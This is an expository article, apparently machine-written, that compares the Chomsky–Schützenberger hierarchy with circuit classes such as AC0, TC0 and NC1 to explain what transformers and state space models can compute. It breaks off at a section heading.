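# Circuit complexity and the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy as measures of what transformers and state space models can compute

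## What are the two ways of ranking languages?

The Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy and circuit complexity both rank languages by how hard they are to recognise. A language here is any set of strings of symbols. The hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of grammar that generates them. It grew out of the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, which the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger later joined, and linguists still use it to study what kind of rules human languages need. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, ranks languages by the Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) that can recognise them.

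Researchers now apply both scales to neural networks, mainly the transformer, which underlies almost all large language models, and the state space model, a recurrent alternative. Most of the proven limits on these networks are stated in terms of circuits. For example, a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can recognize only languages in a circuit class called TC0. A language that is low on one scale can be high on the other.

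### Formal languages and recognition

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, and Σ* is the set of all such strings. A formal language is any subset of Σ*. For example, if Σ = {a, b}, then {ab, aabb, aaabbb, …} is a formal language, abbreviated aⁿbⁿ.

*Three Models for the Description of Language* (Chomsky, 1956) applied this definition to linguistics. It treats English as a set of sentences, each a finite string, and a grammar of English as a device that produces exactly those sentences. Any usable grammar has to be finite. There are only countably many finite grammars but uncountably many sets of strings, so most languages have no grammar, whatever theory of grammar one adopts.

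A device recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language, whatever its length, and accepts no others. What "accept" means depends on the device. A grammar accepts a string if its rules can derive it. An automaton reads the string one symbol at a time and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each length, and the family accepts a string if the circuit for that string's length outputs 1. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual convention for neural networks, in which an output layer turns the last layer's vector at one position into a probability, and the network accepts if that probability is at least ½. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) instead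 uses a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the network accepts if the sum is positive.

The condition "at every length" matters because, as Strobl and colleagues point out, a cap on length makes every language finite, and most of the differences between classes of languages then vanish. Even the weakest automaton can recognize a finite language by storing its strings as a list. The condition is demanding and can look unrealistic, since every real model has a longest input it can take. Chomsky had answered the same objection about English sentences in much the same way. With a cap on length, he replied, a finite-state grammar of English does exist, but it would be so complex as to be of little use or interest.

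### Four kinds of grammar, four kinds of machine

A grammar in this tradition is a list of rewriting rules. Capital letters are placeholders that must eventually be replaced, and small letters are the symbols of the finished string. The two rules S → aSb and S → ab are enough to generate aⁿbⁿ. For example, applying the first rule twice and then the second once turns S into aSb, then aaSbb, then aaabbb.

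The hierarchy sorts grammars by the form their rules may take. Each form matches a type of machine, and the machines differ only in their memory. In the table, Greek letters stand for any string of placeholders and symbols.

| Class | Form of the rules | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A → a, or A → aB | Finite automaton: a fixed number of states and no other memory | PARITY |
| Context-free | A → α | Pushdown automaton: a finite automaton with a stack | aⁿbⁿ |
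| Context-sensitive | αAβ → αγβ, with γ not empty | Linearly bounded machine: a Turing machine whose tape is at most a constant times as long as the input | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
| Recursively enumerable | any rewriting rule | Turing machine: unlimited tape | descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

Every class strictly contains the ones above it in the table.

A finite automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming symbol. *One model for the learning of language* offers English adjectives as a natural case: speakers can pile up as many as they like before a noun, and a single state with a loop back to itself produces the pattern. PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and every 1 switches between them. (Some authors, Lin and Barcelo among them,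 define PARITY by an even count. Swapping accept and reject turns one version into the other.)

A regular language can require an automaton to track much more than that. In the S5 word problem, each of the alphabet's 120 symbols stands for one way of rearranging five cups in a row, so a string is a sequence of shuffles. A string is in the language if the whole sequence puts every cup back where it started, or in mathematical terms, if the permutations compose to the identity. For example, swapping the first two cups twice gives a string in the language, but swapping them only once does not. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the cups, recognises this language by applying each shuffle in turn. Computing a system's current state from a sequence of updates is called state tracking, and the S5 word problem is its standard test case.

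Finite automata cannot recognize aⁿbⁿ because the machine must have stored the number of a's when the b's begin, and that number can exceed any fixed number of states. A machine with a stack can recognize it by pushing a marker for each a, popping one for each b, and accepting if the stack empties exactly at the end. A stack is also enough to recognize MAJORITY, the set of bit strings in which more than half of the bits are 1. In this case, the stack stores the current surplus of one bit over the other.

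The main use of a stack is matching brackets. Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested brackets of k kinds, and its grammar has a rule S → (ᵢ S )ᵢ S for each kind i, plus a rule that erases S. With round and square brackets, ([]) is in Dyck-2 and ([)] is not. A single counter is enough for Dyck-1. It goes up by one for each opening bracket and down by one for each closing bracket, and it must never go below zero and must end at zero. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) explains why counters are not enough for two kinds of bracket. After m opening brackets there are 2ᵐ possible sequences, each of which needs a different sequence of closing brackets, but a machine with a fixed number of counters has only polynomially many memory configurations. A stack can store the whole sequence. Dyck languages matter beyond brackets because of a theorem that Chomsky and Schützenberger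 published in 1963, which says that every context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck language by keeping only the strings that also belong to some regular language, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string.

Pushdown automata must be nondeterministic to cover all context-free languages. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves at a given step, and it accepts if any sequence of choices succeeds. For example, to recognize mirror-image strings such as abba, the automaton pushes the first half onto its stack, then pops it while matching it against the second half. Nothing in the string marks the middle, so the automaton needs the option to start popping at any point.

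A machine with one stack can read back what it stored only once and in reverse order, so it cannot recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ or the copy language ww. In aⁿbⁿcⁿ, it uses up its record of the a's while checking the b's and has nothing left to compare with the c's. The copy language contains every string made of some string w written twice in a row, such as abbabb. The second half starts with the first symbol of w, which is at the bottom of the stack. A linearly bounded machine can recognize both languages because it can move back and forth over its tape and cross symbols off.

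The unrestricted Turing machine is at the top of the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy. It may run forever on a string outside the language, so this class includes undecidable languages, for which no program always stops with the right answer. The classic example is the set of Turing machines that halt.

### Circuits, and why depth is time

A Boolean circuit is a diagram of gates joined by wires, with no loops. AND, OR and NOT gates combine the input bits, and one gate outputs the answer. If the alphabet has more than two symbols, each symbol is encoded as a short block of bits; the 120 shuffles need seven bits each. A circuit's size is the number of nodes, including inputs. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Its fan-in is the largest number of wires that enter any one gate.

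A circuit can compute MAJORITY on five bits, x₁ to x₅, with one AND gate for each of the ten ways to choose three bits and a single OR gate that combines the ten results. On the input 10110, the AND gate for x₁, x₃ and x₄ outputs 1, so the OR gate outputs 1 and the circuit accepts. On 10010, only two bits are 1, so all ten AND gates output 0 and the circuit rejects. This circuit has size 16, counting the five inputs, depth 2 and fan-in 10. If gates may have only two inputs, each three-bit AND takes two gates and the ten-input OR becomes a tree of nine gates, which increases the size to 34 and the depth to 6.

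The same design needs far more gates as the input grows: 352,716 AND gates for 21 bits and about 2 × 10²⁹ for 101 bits. A cleverer design cannot fully solve this, because no family of AND, OR and NOT circuits computes majority with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, trace this theorem to work that Furst, Saxe and Sipser published in 1984.

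Ranking languages by the circuits they need is not very informative unless circuit size is limited. With exponentially many gates, a circuit can contain a table of the right answers, so every language has a circuit family. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, show by counting circuits that, from n = 100 on, almost all functions of n bits require at least 2ⁿ/(10n) gates of fan-in two. The circuit classes therefore all limit circuits to polynomial size, and they differ in depth and in the gates they allow.

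AC0 contains the languages that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise, using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 has the same definition with one more kind of gate, MAJ, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. (Sources disagree about ties, but an extra input wire with a constant value converts one convention into the other.) A single MAJ gate can replace the five-bit circuit. Constant wires can also shift the gate's threshold. With two extra wires that always carry 0, for example, the gate outputs 1 only when at least four of the original five inputs are 1. TC0 circuits can count the exact number of 1s in one parallel step by using a row of such gates, one for each threshold.

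NC1 limits gates to at most two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Arora and Barak build an NC1 circuit for PARITY as a binary tree. Its left and right subtrees find the parities of the first and second halves of the bits, and a few gates at the top combine the two results. A thousand bits take ten levels of combining, and a million take twenty. NC1 contains TC0 because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can replace an AND or OR gate with many inputs, and a somewhat more complicated circuit of logarithmic depth can replace a MAJ gate.

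The two remaining classes come from Turing machines. L contains the languages that a machine can decide with a read-only input and a working memory of O(log n) cells, enough for a few counters or pointers into the input. P contains those that a machine can decide in polynomial time. The classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Only the first step has been proven strict. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it remains open even whether TC0 is smaller than P. Many claims that a problem lies outside TC0 therefore depend on a conjecture.

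A circuit's depth represents parallel time. If every gate has its own processor, all the gates whose inputs are ready can fire at once, so the running time depends on the longest path through the circuit and hardly at all on the number of gates. Size measures how much hardware the computation needs. Arora and Barak also argue the converse, that a parallel computer with N processors running for D steps unrolls into a circuit with D layers of N nodes, where each node does the work of one processor at one step. For example, the school method of addition carries digits from right to left and takes n steps for n-bit numbers, while a parallel method, carry lookahead, uses about n processors and finishes in O(log n) steps.

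### Uniformity

A circuit family has a separate circuit for each input length, and the definitions so far don't require these circuits to be related.

A language over the single symbol 1 contains at most one string of each length, so the circuit for length n only has to give one fixed answer on the string of n 1s. The circuit can be an AND of all the inputs if that string belongs to the language, and can always output 0 if it does not. Both circuits are small and have constant depth. Suppose all Turing machines are numbered M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The language of all strings 1ⁿ such that Mₙ outputs 1 on 1ⁿ is undecidable, yet Arora and Barak observe that it has circuits of linear size. These circuits exist, but no procedure can determine which one is correct at each length. Without a further condition, even AC0, the smallest of the classes above, contains undecidable languages.

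The further condition is uniformity, which requires that one simple procedure can generate all of a family's circuits from the input length. Definitions differ in how simple the procedure must be. In an L-uniform family, a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can determine the type of any gate i and whether its output feeds gate j. DLOGTIME-uniformity, which Strobl and colleagues use by default when they compare circuit classes with the Chomsky hierarchy, requires a machine to do this in logarithmic time. L-uniform circuits of polynomial size and unlimited depth recognise exactly the languages in P, so restricting only the depth and gates of these circuits gives L-uniform AC0 or TC0.

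Uniformity also makes the comparison with neural networks fair, because a trained network applies a single set of weights to inputs of every length. Some theoretical constructions let the weights or the size of the network change with the input length n. Strobl and colleagues count this as a form of non-uniformity, because learning such a network from data would require learning a new one for each maximum length.

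### How a transformer and a state space model compute

Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuit complexity suits transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy does. The hierarchy suits devices that move from one state to the next as they read their input, as older recurrent networks do, but transformers do not work that way.

A transformer first turns each input symbol, or token, into a vector xᵢ, the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position i. Each layer then multiplies every xᵢ by three matrices of learned weights to obtain a query, a key and a value:

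qᵢ = Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = K xᵢ,  vᵢ = V xᵢ

The step called attention compares the query at position i with the key at every position j, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Here d is the length of the query and key vectors:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,  αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Position i receives the weighted average of the values, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and O, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are further learned weights:

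yᵢ = xᵢ + O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + W₂ ReLU(W₁ yᵢ + b₁) + b₂

Real transformers run several attention steps in parallel in each layer and rescale the vectors. Models that generate text add a mask that restricts position i to drawing on positions up to i.

The new vector xᵢ′ depends on the old vectors at other positions, not on their new ones, so the layer can compute all n positions at once. The next layer repeats the process. A longer input makes the computation wider, with about n² pairs of positions to score in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

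A transformer can compute MAJORITY with one layer. If Q is zero, all scores are equal and every weight αᵢⱼ is 1/n. If the value is +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0, attention computes the average of these values, which is positive exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s. The output layer then only has to test the sign.

A state space model, or SSM, goes through the input in order and carries a state vector hₜ along. Its core is a linear recurrence:

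hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ,  zₜ = Cₜ hₜ

The matrix Aₜ determines how much of the old state is kept and in what form, Bₜ adds the new token, and Cₜ produces the output zₜ. Some designs use the same matrices at every step, while in others, such as Mamba, some of the matrices depend on the current token. An SSM can also recognise MAJORITY. If the state is one-dimensional, A = B = 1, and each 1 is input as +1 and each 0 as −1, then the state is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s.

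On paper this looks as sequential as a finite automaton. An older recurrent network really is sequential, because it applies a nonlinear function such as tanh at each step, and step t cannot begin until step t − 1 has finished. Without that function the recurrence unrolls. Starting from h₀ = 0, three steps give

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

and longer inputs give longer sums of the same kind. Matrix multiplication allows any grouping of the factors, so a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then pairs of pairs, in a tree like the one for PARITY. The number of parallel steps then grows with the logarithm of the input length instead of with the length itself, and this is what makes SSMs practical to train on long texts.

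## Why do the two rankings cross?

The two rankings cross wherever one language is lower than another in the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy but has higher circuit complexity. For example, PARITY is regular and the copy language ww is not context-free, yet ww is in AC0 and PARITY is not. This crossing is proven, but a wider one, between the S5 word problem and the Dyck languages, depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

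### PARITY and the copy language

Write a as 0 and b as 1. For strings of even length n, let m = n/2. The circuit for ww compares each bit in the first half with the bit m places later:

AND over i = 1, …, m of [ (xᵢ AND xᵢ₊ₘ) OR (NOT xᵢ AND NOT xᵢ₊ₘ) ]

The part in square brackets is 1 exactly when the two bits agree. On abbabb, which becomes 011011, the circuit compares the first bit with the fourth, the second with the fifth and the third with the sixth. All three pairs match, so it outputs 1. This circuit has six inputs, six NOT gates, six small AND gates, three OR gates and a final AND, 22 nodes in all. At length n it has 7n/2 + 1 nodes, and its depth is always 4. For odd lengths the circuit outputs 0. Halving n and adding gives the position of every wire, so the family is uniform.

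The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is even easier. It has at most one string of each length, for example aabbcc at length six, so a single AND gate with NOT gates on some of its inputs can check every symbol against that string.

The pumping lemma shows that neither aⁿbⁿcⁿ nor ww is context-free. If a grammar derives a long enough string, some placeholder A must reappear inside its own expansion. Cutting out the part of the derivation between the two A's leaves a valid derivation of a shorter string. So every context-free language has a number p such that any string in it of length p or more stays in the language after some symbols are removed from a stretch of at most p symbols. In aᵖbᵖcᵖ, no stretch of p symbols contains both a's and c's, so the cut leaves at least one letter with its full count of p and another with fewer. The shorter string is not in aⁿbⁿcⁿ, so the language is not context-free. For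 ww, we can use the string aᵖbᵖaᵖbᵖ. The cut cannot reach both blocks of a's or both blocks of b's, so the two halves of the shorter string do not match.

The harder part of proving that the rankings cross is showing that PARITY is outside AC0. The proof is easy for depth-two circuits. If an AND gate in an OR of ANDs does not depend on some bit xᵢ, then whenever it outputs 1 on a string, it also outputs 1 on the string with xᵢ flipped. The circuit then outputs 1 on two strings with different parities, so it does not compute PARITY. Every AND gate that ever outputs 1 must therefore depend on all n bits, so it outputs 1 on exactly one string. The circuit needs one such gate for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings with odd parity, which is 16 gates for five bits and about 10³⁰ for 101 bits.

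Furst, Saxe and Sipser extended this to every constant depth in 1984 (Ajtai had found a proof independently), using a method called random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. An AND gate that reads many bits almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, and an OR gate that reads many almost certainly receives a 1 and does the same. The remaining gates next to the inputs depend on only a few free bits. With high probability, an OR of such small ANDs also depends on few enough bits to be rewritten as an AND of small ORs. The new AND gates then merge with the AND gates one layer up, so the circuit has one layer fewer. It still has to compute PARITY, or its opposite, on the free bits. If a polynomial-size circuit of constant depth could compute PARITY, a constant number of rounds would reduce it to a polynomial-size circuit of depth two that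 computes PARITY on a number of bits that is still a fixed power of n. The depth-two argument shows that no such circuit exists.

Researchers are still finding new proofs of this theorem. *All reports in year 2026* (2026), a list from the online archive Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), includes one by Oliver Korten that works down from the output gate. It also includes Gao, Ji and Liu's simplification of OpenAI's proof that the quantum counterpart of AC0 cannot compute PARITY either.

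PARITY is in TC0 because a circuit with MAJ gates can count the 1s and then use an OR over the possible odd counts to check whether the count is odd.

### Barrington's theorem

The S5 word problem is also regular, but counting does not seem to help with it. In 1989 David Barrington proved that it is NC1-complete, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that every language in NC1 can be translated into it.

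The shuffle problem is in NC1 because a circuit can compose the shuffles in a binary tree, as the NC1 circuit for PARITY combines its bits, and each composition needs only a small fixed circuit. Every regular language is in NC1 for the same reason, since each symbol acts as a function on the automaton's states and there are only finitely many such functions to compose.

The translation in the other direction, from logic gates into shuffles, is more surprising. The aim is to write a list of instructions for shuffling the five cups. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one shuffle if the bit is 1 and another, or none, if it is 0. At the end of the list, the cups should be in their original order if the circuit outputs 0 and in one fixed, different order if it outputs 1.

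Take a single AND gate on x₁ and x₂. Let α be the shuffle that moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let β move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Their inverses, α⁻¹ and β⁻¹, undo them. The list has four instructions:

1. If x₁ = 1, apply α.
2. If x₂ = 1, apply β.
3. If x₁ = 1, apply α⁻¹.
4. If x₂ = 1, apply β⁻¹.

If both bits are 0, nothing moves. If only x₁ is 1, α and α⁻¹ cancel, and if only x₂ is 1, β and β⁻¹ cancel. If both are 1, β comes between α and its inverse, so they no longer cancel. The cup that starts in place 1 moves to place 2, back to 1, then to 5, and ends in place 3. The overall shuffle, γ, moves the cups from 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. The cups end up out of order exactly when x₁ AND x₂ is true.

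The product αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ is the commutator of α and β. The trick can be repeated because γ, like α and β, is a single cycle through all five places. Any such cycle can be turned into any other by putting a fixed shuffle before it and the inverse of that shuffle after it. A list that produces γ when some gate outputs 1 can therefore be adapted to serve as α or β in a larger AND. Adding γ⁻¹ to the end of the list gives a NOT gate, because the cups are then out of order when the gate's input is 0 and in order when it is 1. AND and NOT together give OR. The fixed shuffles merge into neighbouring instructions and add no length, but each layer of AND gates can make the list four times as long, because it uses each of two shorter lists twice. A circuit of depth d therefore becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ instructions. If d = c log₂ n, this bound is n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n.

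A TC0 circuit for the S5 word problem would therefore give a TC0 circuit for every language in NC1, because we can put the translation in front of it. The translation takes almost no computation, since each shuffle depends on a single input bit. So the S5 word problem is in TC0 if and only if TC0 = NC1.

Dyck-k, which no finite automaton can recognise, is in TC0 for every k. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) expresses the test in a logic that can count positions. The test computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, and checks that it never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several kinds of bracket, the two brackets in each pair must also be of the same kind. A circuit can find the pairs from the depths, because the partner of an opening bracket at depth d is at the first later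 position where the depth is d − 1. In ([)] the depths are 1, 2, 1, 0, so the round bracket at the start pairs with the square one at the end, and the circuit rejects the string. The circuit can examine all pairs of positions at once, so a constant number of layers is enough.

Recognising the Dyck languages does require counting. Suppose AC0 circuits recognised Dyck-1. To test whether a string of n bits has exactly k 1s, write n opening brackets, then the string with each 1 as an opening bracket and each 0 as a closing one, then 2k closing brackets. The depth after the middle part is twice the number of 1s, so the sequence balances exactly when that number is k. Taking the OR of these tests over all odd k would then put PARITY in AC0, which is impossible.

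### Which regular languages are easy in parallel?

In 1992, Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien classified the regular languages by circuit class. Each string acts as a function on the states of the smallest automaton for a language. Some of these functions may permute a set of states, so that further input can undo the change. A collection of such permutations that is closed under composition and inverses is a group, and the language's circuit class depends on which groups are present.

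A regular language is called aperiodic if the state transformations of its minimal automaton contain only trivial groups, those with a single element. Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the aperiodic languages are exactly the star-free languages, which can be defined with union, concatenation and complement but without repetition. An example is the set of strings over a and b with no two b's in a row. An AC0 circuit can recognise this language by checking every neighbouring pair at once, and AC0 circuits can recognise every other star-free language too.

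The regular languages in AC0 include slightly more than the star-free ones. For example, the language of even-length strings is in AC0 but isn't star-free. Its automaton switches between two states, as PARITY's does, but it switches on every symbol. The final state therefore depends only on the input's length, which is fixed for each circuit. A regular language is in AC0 exactly when no set of strings of the same length acts on the states of its minimal automaton as a nontrivial group. PARITY fails this condition at length one, because 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 switches it.

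The circuit complexity of the other regular languages depends on whether their groups are solvable. A group is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with the group generated by its commutators eventually leaves only the shuffle that changes nothing. The group of shuffles of three cups is solvable because its commutators are all rotations, and rotations commute, so the second step leaves only that shuffle.

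For a solvable group, a circuit can replace composition with counting in a few stages. If the three cups are in a circle, every shuffle is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, perhaps followed by a flip that swaps two fixed places. After an odd number of flips, later rotations count in the opposite direction. A circuit can count the flips before each shuffle in parallel, give each rotation a plus sign if that count is even and a minus sign if it is odd, and add the signed rotations modulo 3. For example, two shuffles that each rotate by one place and then flip give 1 − 1 = 0 and an even number of flips, so they restore the original order. These steps take constant depth and gates that count modulo a fixed number, so TC0 circuits can do them.

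With five cups, the first round of commutators generates the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce, and every later round generates the same 60. Barrington's construction needs non-trivial commutators at every round, so it works for any non-solvable group. A regular language whose automaton contains such a group is NC1-complete. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the regular languages in TC0 are exactly those whose automata contain only solvable groups.

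A regular language's circuit complexity depends little on how many states its automaton needs. An automaton that follows one of the five cups needs only five states, yet its language is as hard as the full S5 word problem. Checking whether the number of 1s is a multiple of 1,000 takes 1,000 states but is in TC0. Five states is the minimum for a hard case, because all groups of permutations of four or fewer objects are solvable.

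### Context-free languages from AC0 upwards

The context-free languages spread even further across the circuit classes. The language aⁿbⁿ is in AC0, by the same one-gate check as aⁿbⁿcⁿ. So is the set of mirror-image strings such as abba. Its circuit is the one for ww, rewired to compare the first symbol with the last instead of with the one halfway along. The order of the second half matters when a machine relies on a stack, but a circuit can read any position equally well.

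Other context-free languages are as hard as the S5 word problem. One is the set of true Boolean formulas written with constants, such as (1∧(0∨1)). Its grammar uses the placeholders T for true formulas and F for false ones, in rules such as T → (T∧T), T → (F∨T) and F → (F∨F). Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that NC1 circuits can evaluate such formulas. Evaluating them is also NC1-complete, because a circuit of logarithmic depth unfolds into a formula of polynomial size.

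The upper limit comes from a context-free language that Sheila Greibach constructed in 1973. Any other context-free language reduces to it by replacing each input symbol with a fixed string (the empty string aside), so a fast parallel parser for it could be used to parse all of them. The matching complexity class is LOGCFL, which consists of the languages that a machine with logarithmic memory can translate into a context-free one. LOGCFL lies between L and P.

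LOGCFL is also the class of problems solved by circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, with OR gates of any fan-in and AND gates of fan-in two. Such a circuit can parse because a parse tree with two branches at each node has a subtree that covers between a third and two thirds of the string. An OR gate ranges over every possible subtree, an AND gate requires both the subtree and the rest of the tree to be valid, and the process repeats on both pieces. The number of rounds is logarithmic even when the tree is very deep.

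Greibach's language is probably outside NC1, but no one can prove it. Li and Zhong (2026) note in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* that no one has even proved, for any explicit function, that logarithmic-depth circuits computing it need more than linear size.

### Is TC0 still not known to differ from NC1?

Many old problems in complexity theory were solved in the autumn of 2026, so any statement of this one's status should be dated. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, reported that one of the manuscripts proves that randomness adds no power to machines with logarithmic memory. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this result as an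 analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply.

TC0 versus NC1 does not seem to be among the problems that were solved. None of the 2026 reports that ECCC had listed by late November announces that the two classes are equal or that they differ. P versus NP was also open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An answer to it would not settle TC0 versus NC1, because P ≠ NP is compatible with TC0 = NC1.

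The known lower bounds for TC0 are very weak. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no one has proved a strong bound even for threshold circuits of depth three.

 

The best general lower bound counts wires instead of gates. According to *TC0 wires*, an August 2026 entry in an online catalogue of open problems, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires to compute PARITY, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth five the exponent is about 1.012, so for a million input bits the bound is only about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constant factors.

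A slightly stronger bound of this sort, for the right language, would prove that TC0 ≠ NC1. Suppose TC0 circuits with nᵏ wires could solve the S5 word problem, which amounts to computing the net effect of n shuffles of five cups. We can cut the list of shuffles into blocks of length n^δ for some small δ, run such a circuit on each block, and treat the results as a new, shorter list. After about 1/δ rounds, a single shuffle is left. The combined circuit is deeper but still has constant depth, and it uses only about n^(1 + δ(k−1)) wires, which is as close to linear as we like if δ is small enough. So a proof that the S5 word problem needs n^1.01 wires at every constant depth would establish TC0 ≠ NC1. Allender and Koucký used this kind of argument in 2010 for the evaluation of Boolean formulas. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that even a bound of the 1997 form would be enough, if it held for an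 NC1-complete language and for every c > 1.

One obstacle is that many lower-bound proofs, including the one for PARITY, are what Razborov and Rudich called natural proofs. They contain an efficient test that most random functions pass and all functions with small circuits fail. Naor and Reingold designed functions that TC0 circuits can compute. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient test can tell these functions from random ones, so no natural proof can show that a function lies outside TC0.

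Researchers believe the classes differ mainly because every attempt to flatten NC1 computations to constant depth has failed. That is reasonable evidence, but events in 2026 have made consensus in this field look less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard satisfiability is, and Aaronson briefly lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result.

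### Memory and parallel steps

The two rankings cross because they measure different resources. The Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy ranks automata by the memory they carry from one step to the next. At every level, an automaton reads the input from left to right and can take a step for each symbol. The circuit classes below P mostly rank circuits by depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. They all allow a circuit to have polynomially many gates and to see the whole input at once.

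An automaton for ww must distinguish 2^(n/2) possible first halves by the middle of a string of length n, which takes n/2 bits of memory. A circuit, though, can compare all the matching symbols in the two halves at once, because no comparison depends on another. The S5 word problem needs only seven bits of memory at any length, but each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the previous ones, and their order affects the result. PARITY also updates a state with each symbol, but the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a circuit can just count the ones. The S5 word problem is also hard for common state space models, despite their recurrence.

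The hierarchy also depends on how memory is organized, not just how much is needed. Recognizing aⁿbⁿcⁿ takes only two counters of about log n bits each, while recognizing Dyck-2 can take a number of bits proportional to n. Dyck-2 still ranks lower because a single stack is enough to recognize it.

### Are the two rankings orthogonal?

The two rankings are not strictly orthogonal, because a language's place on one can limit its place on the other. Every regular language is in NC1, and every context-free language is in LOGCFL.

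Every language in uniform TC0 is context-sensitive. A machine can evaluate a constant-depth circuit one gate at a time, starting from the output, if it stores one gate number and one running count for each layer. This takes O(log n) bits in total, far less than the memory of a linearly bounded machine. The converse is provably false, because machines with linear memory can recognize languages that machines with logarithmic memory cannot. For example, the set of true quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x", is context-sensitive but not in uniform TC0.

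The table places the example languages on both rankings. It includes k-Shuffle Dyck, which Hu and colleagues use as a model of crossing dependencies. In this language, each kind of bracket must balance on its own, but different kinds may cross, so ([)] is allowed. All circuit classes in the table are uniform.

| Language | Hierarchy | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| No two b's in a row | Regular | AC0 |
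| PARITY | Regular | TC0, not AC0 |
| S5 word problem | Regular | NC1-complete; outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| aⁿbⁿ; mirror-image strings | Context-free | AC0 |
| MAJORITY; Dyck-1; Dyck-k | Context-free | TC0, not AC0 |
| True Boolean formulas | Context-free | NC1-complete; outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Greibach's hardest language | Context-free | LOGCFL-complete; outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ LOGCFL |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ; ww | Context-sensitive | AC0 |
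| k-Shuffle Dyck, k ≥ 2 | Context-sensitive | TC0, not AC0 |
| True quantified Boolean formulas | Context-sensitive | Outside TC0 |
| Turing machines that halt | Recursively enumerable | Outside every class in the chain |

For non-regular languages, the hierarchy column gives the lowest class that contains the language. The last row depends on the circuits being uniform. Without that condition, the halting problem encoded in unary would be in AC0, and TC0 would no longer be contained in the context-sensitive languages.

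## How is it proved that a transformer stays within TC0?

The proof builds a circuit that computes the same function as the transformer. Each layer multiplies vectors, takes exponentials, adds up n numbers, divides, and runs a small feedforward network. If a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do each of these, stacking the circuits gives a circuit for the whole network. Its depth does not grow with the input length, because the number of layers is fixed.

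The proof needs some limit on the numbers inside the network, because a single fraction can store an entire input. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, let position i contribute 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th prime, if its bit is 1, and nothing if its bit is 0. The string 101 then gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and the prime factors of 10 show that the 1s are in positions 1 and 3. One attention step can add up these fractions. If the next step may apply any function, it can recover the string and look up the answer, so the network could recognise every language, even an undecidable one.

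The usual limit is log precision, which allows each number c log₂ n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. With c = 2 and a million tokens, that is about 40 bits, enough to store a position or a count but far too few to store the input.

### One layer as a circuit

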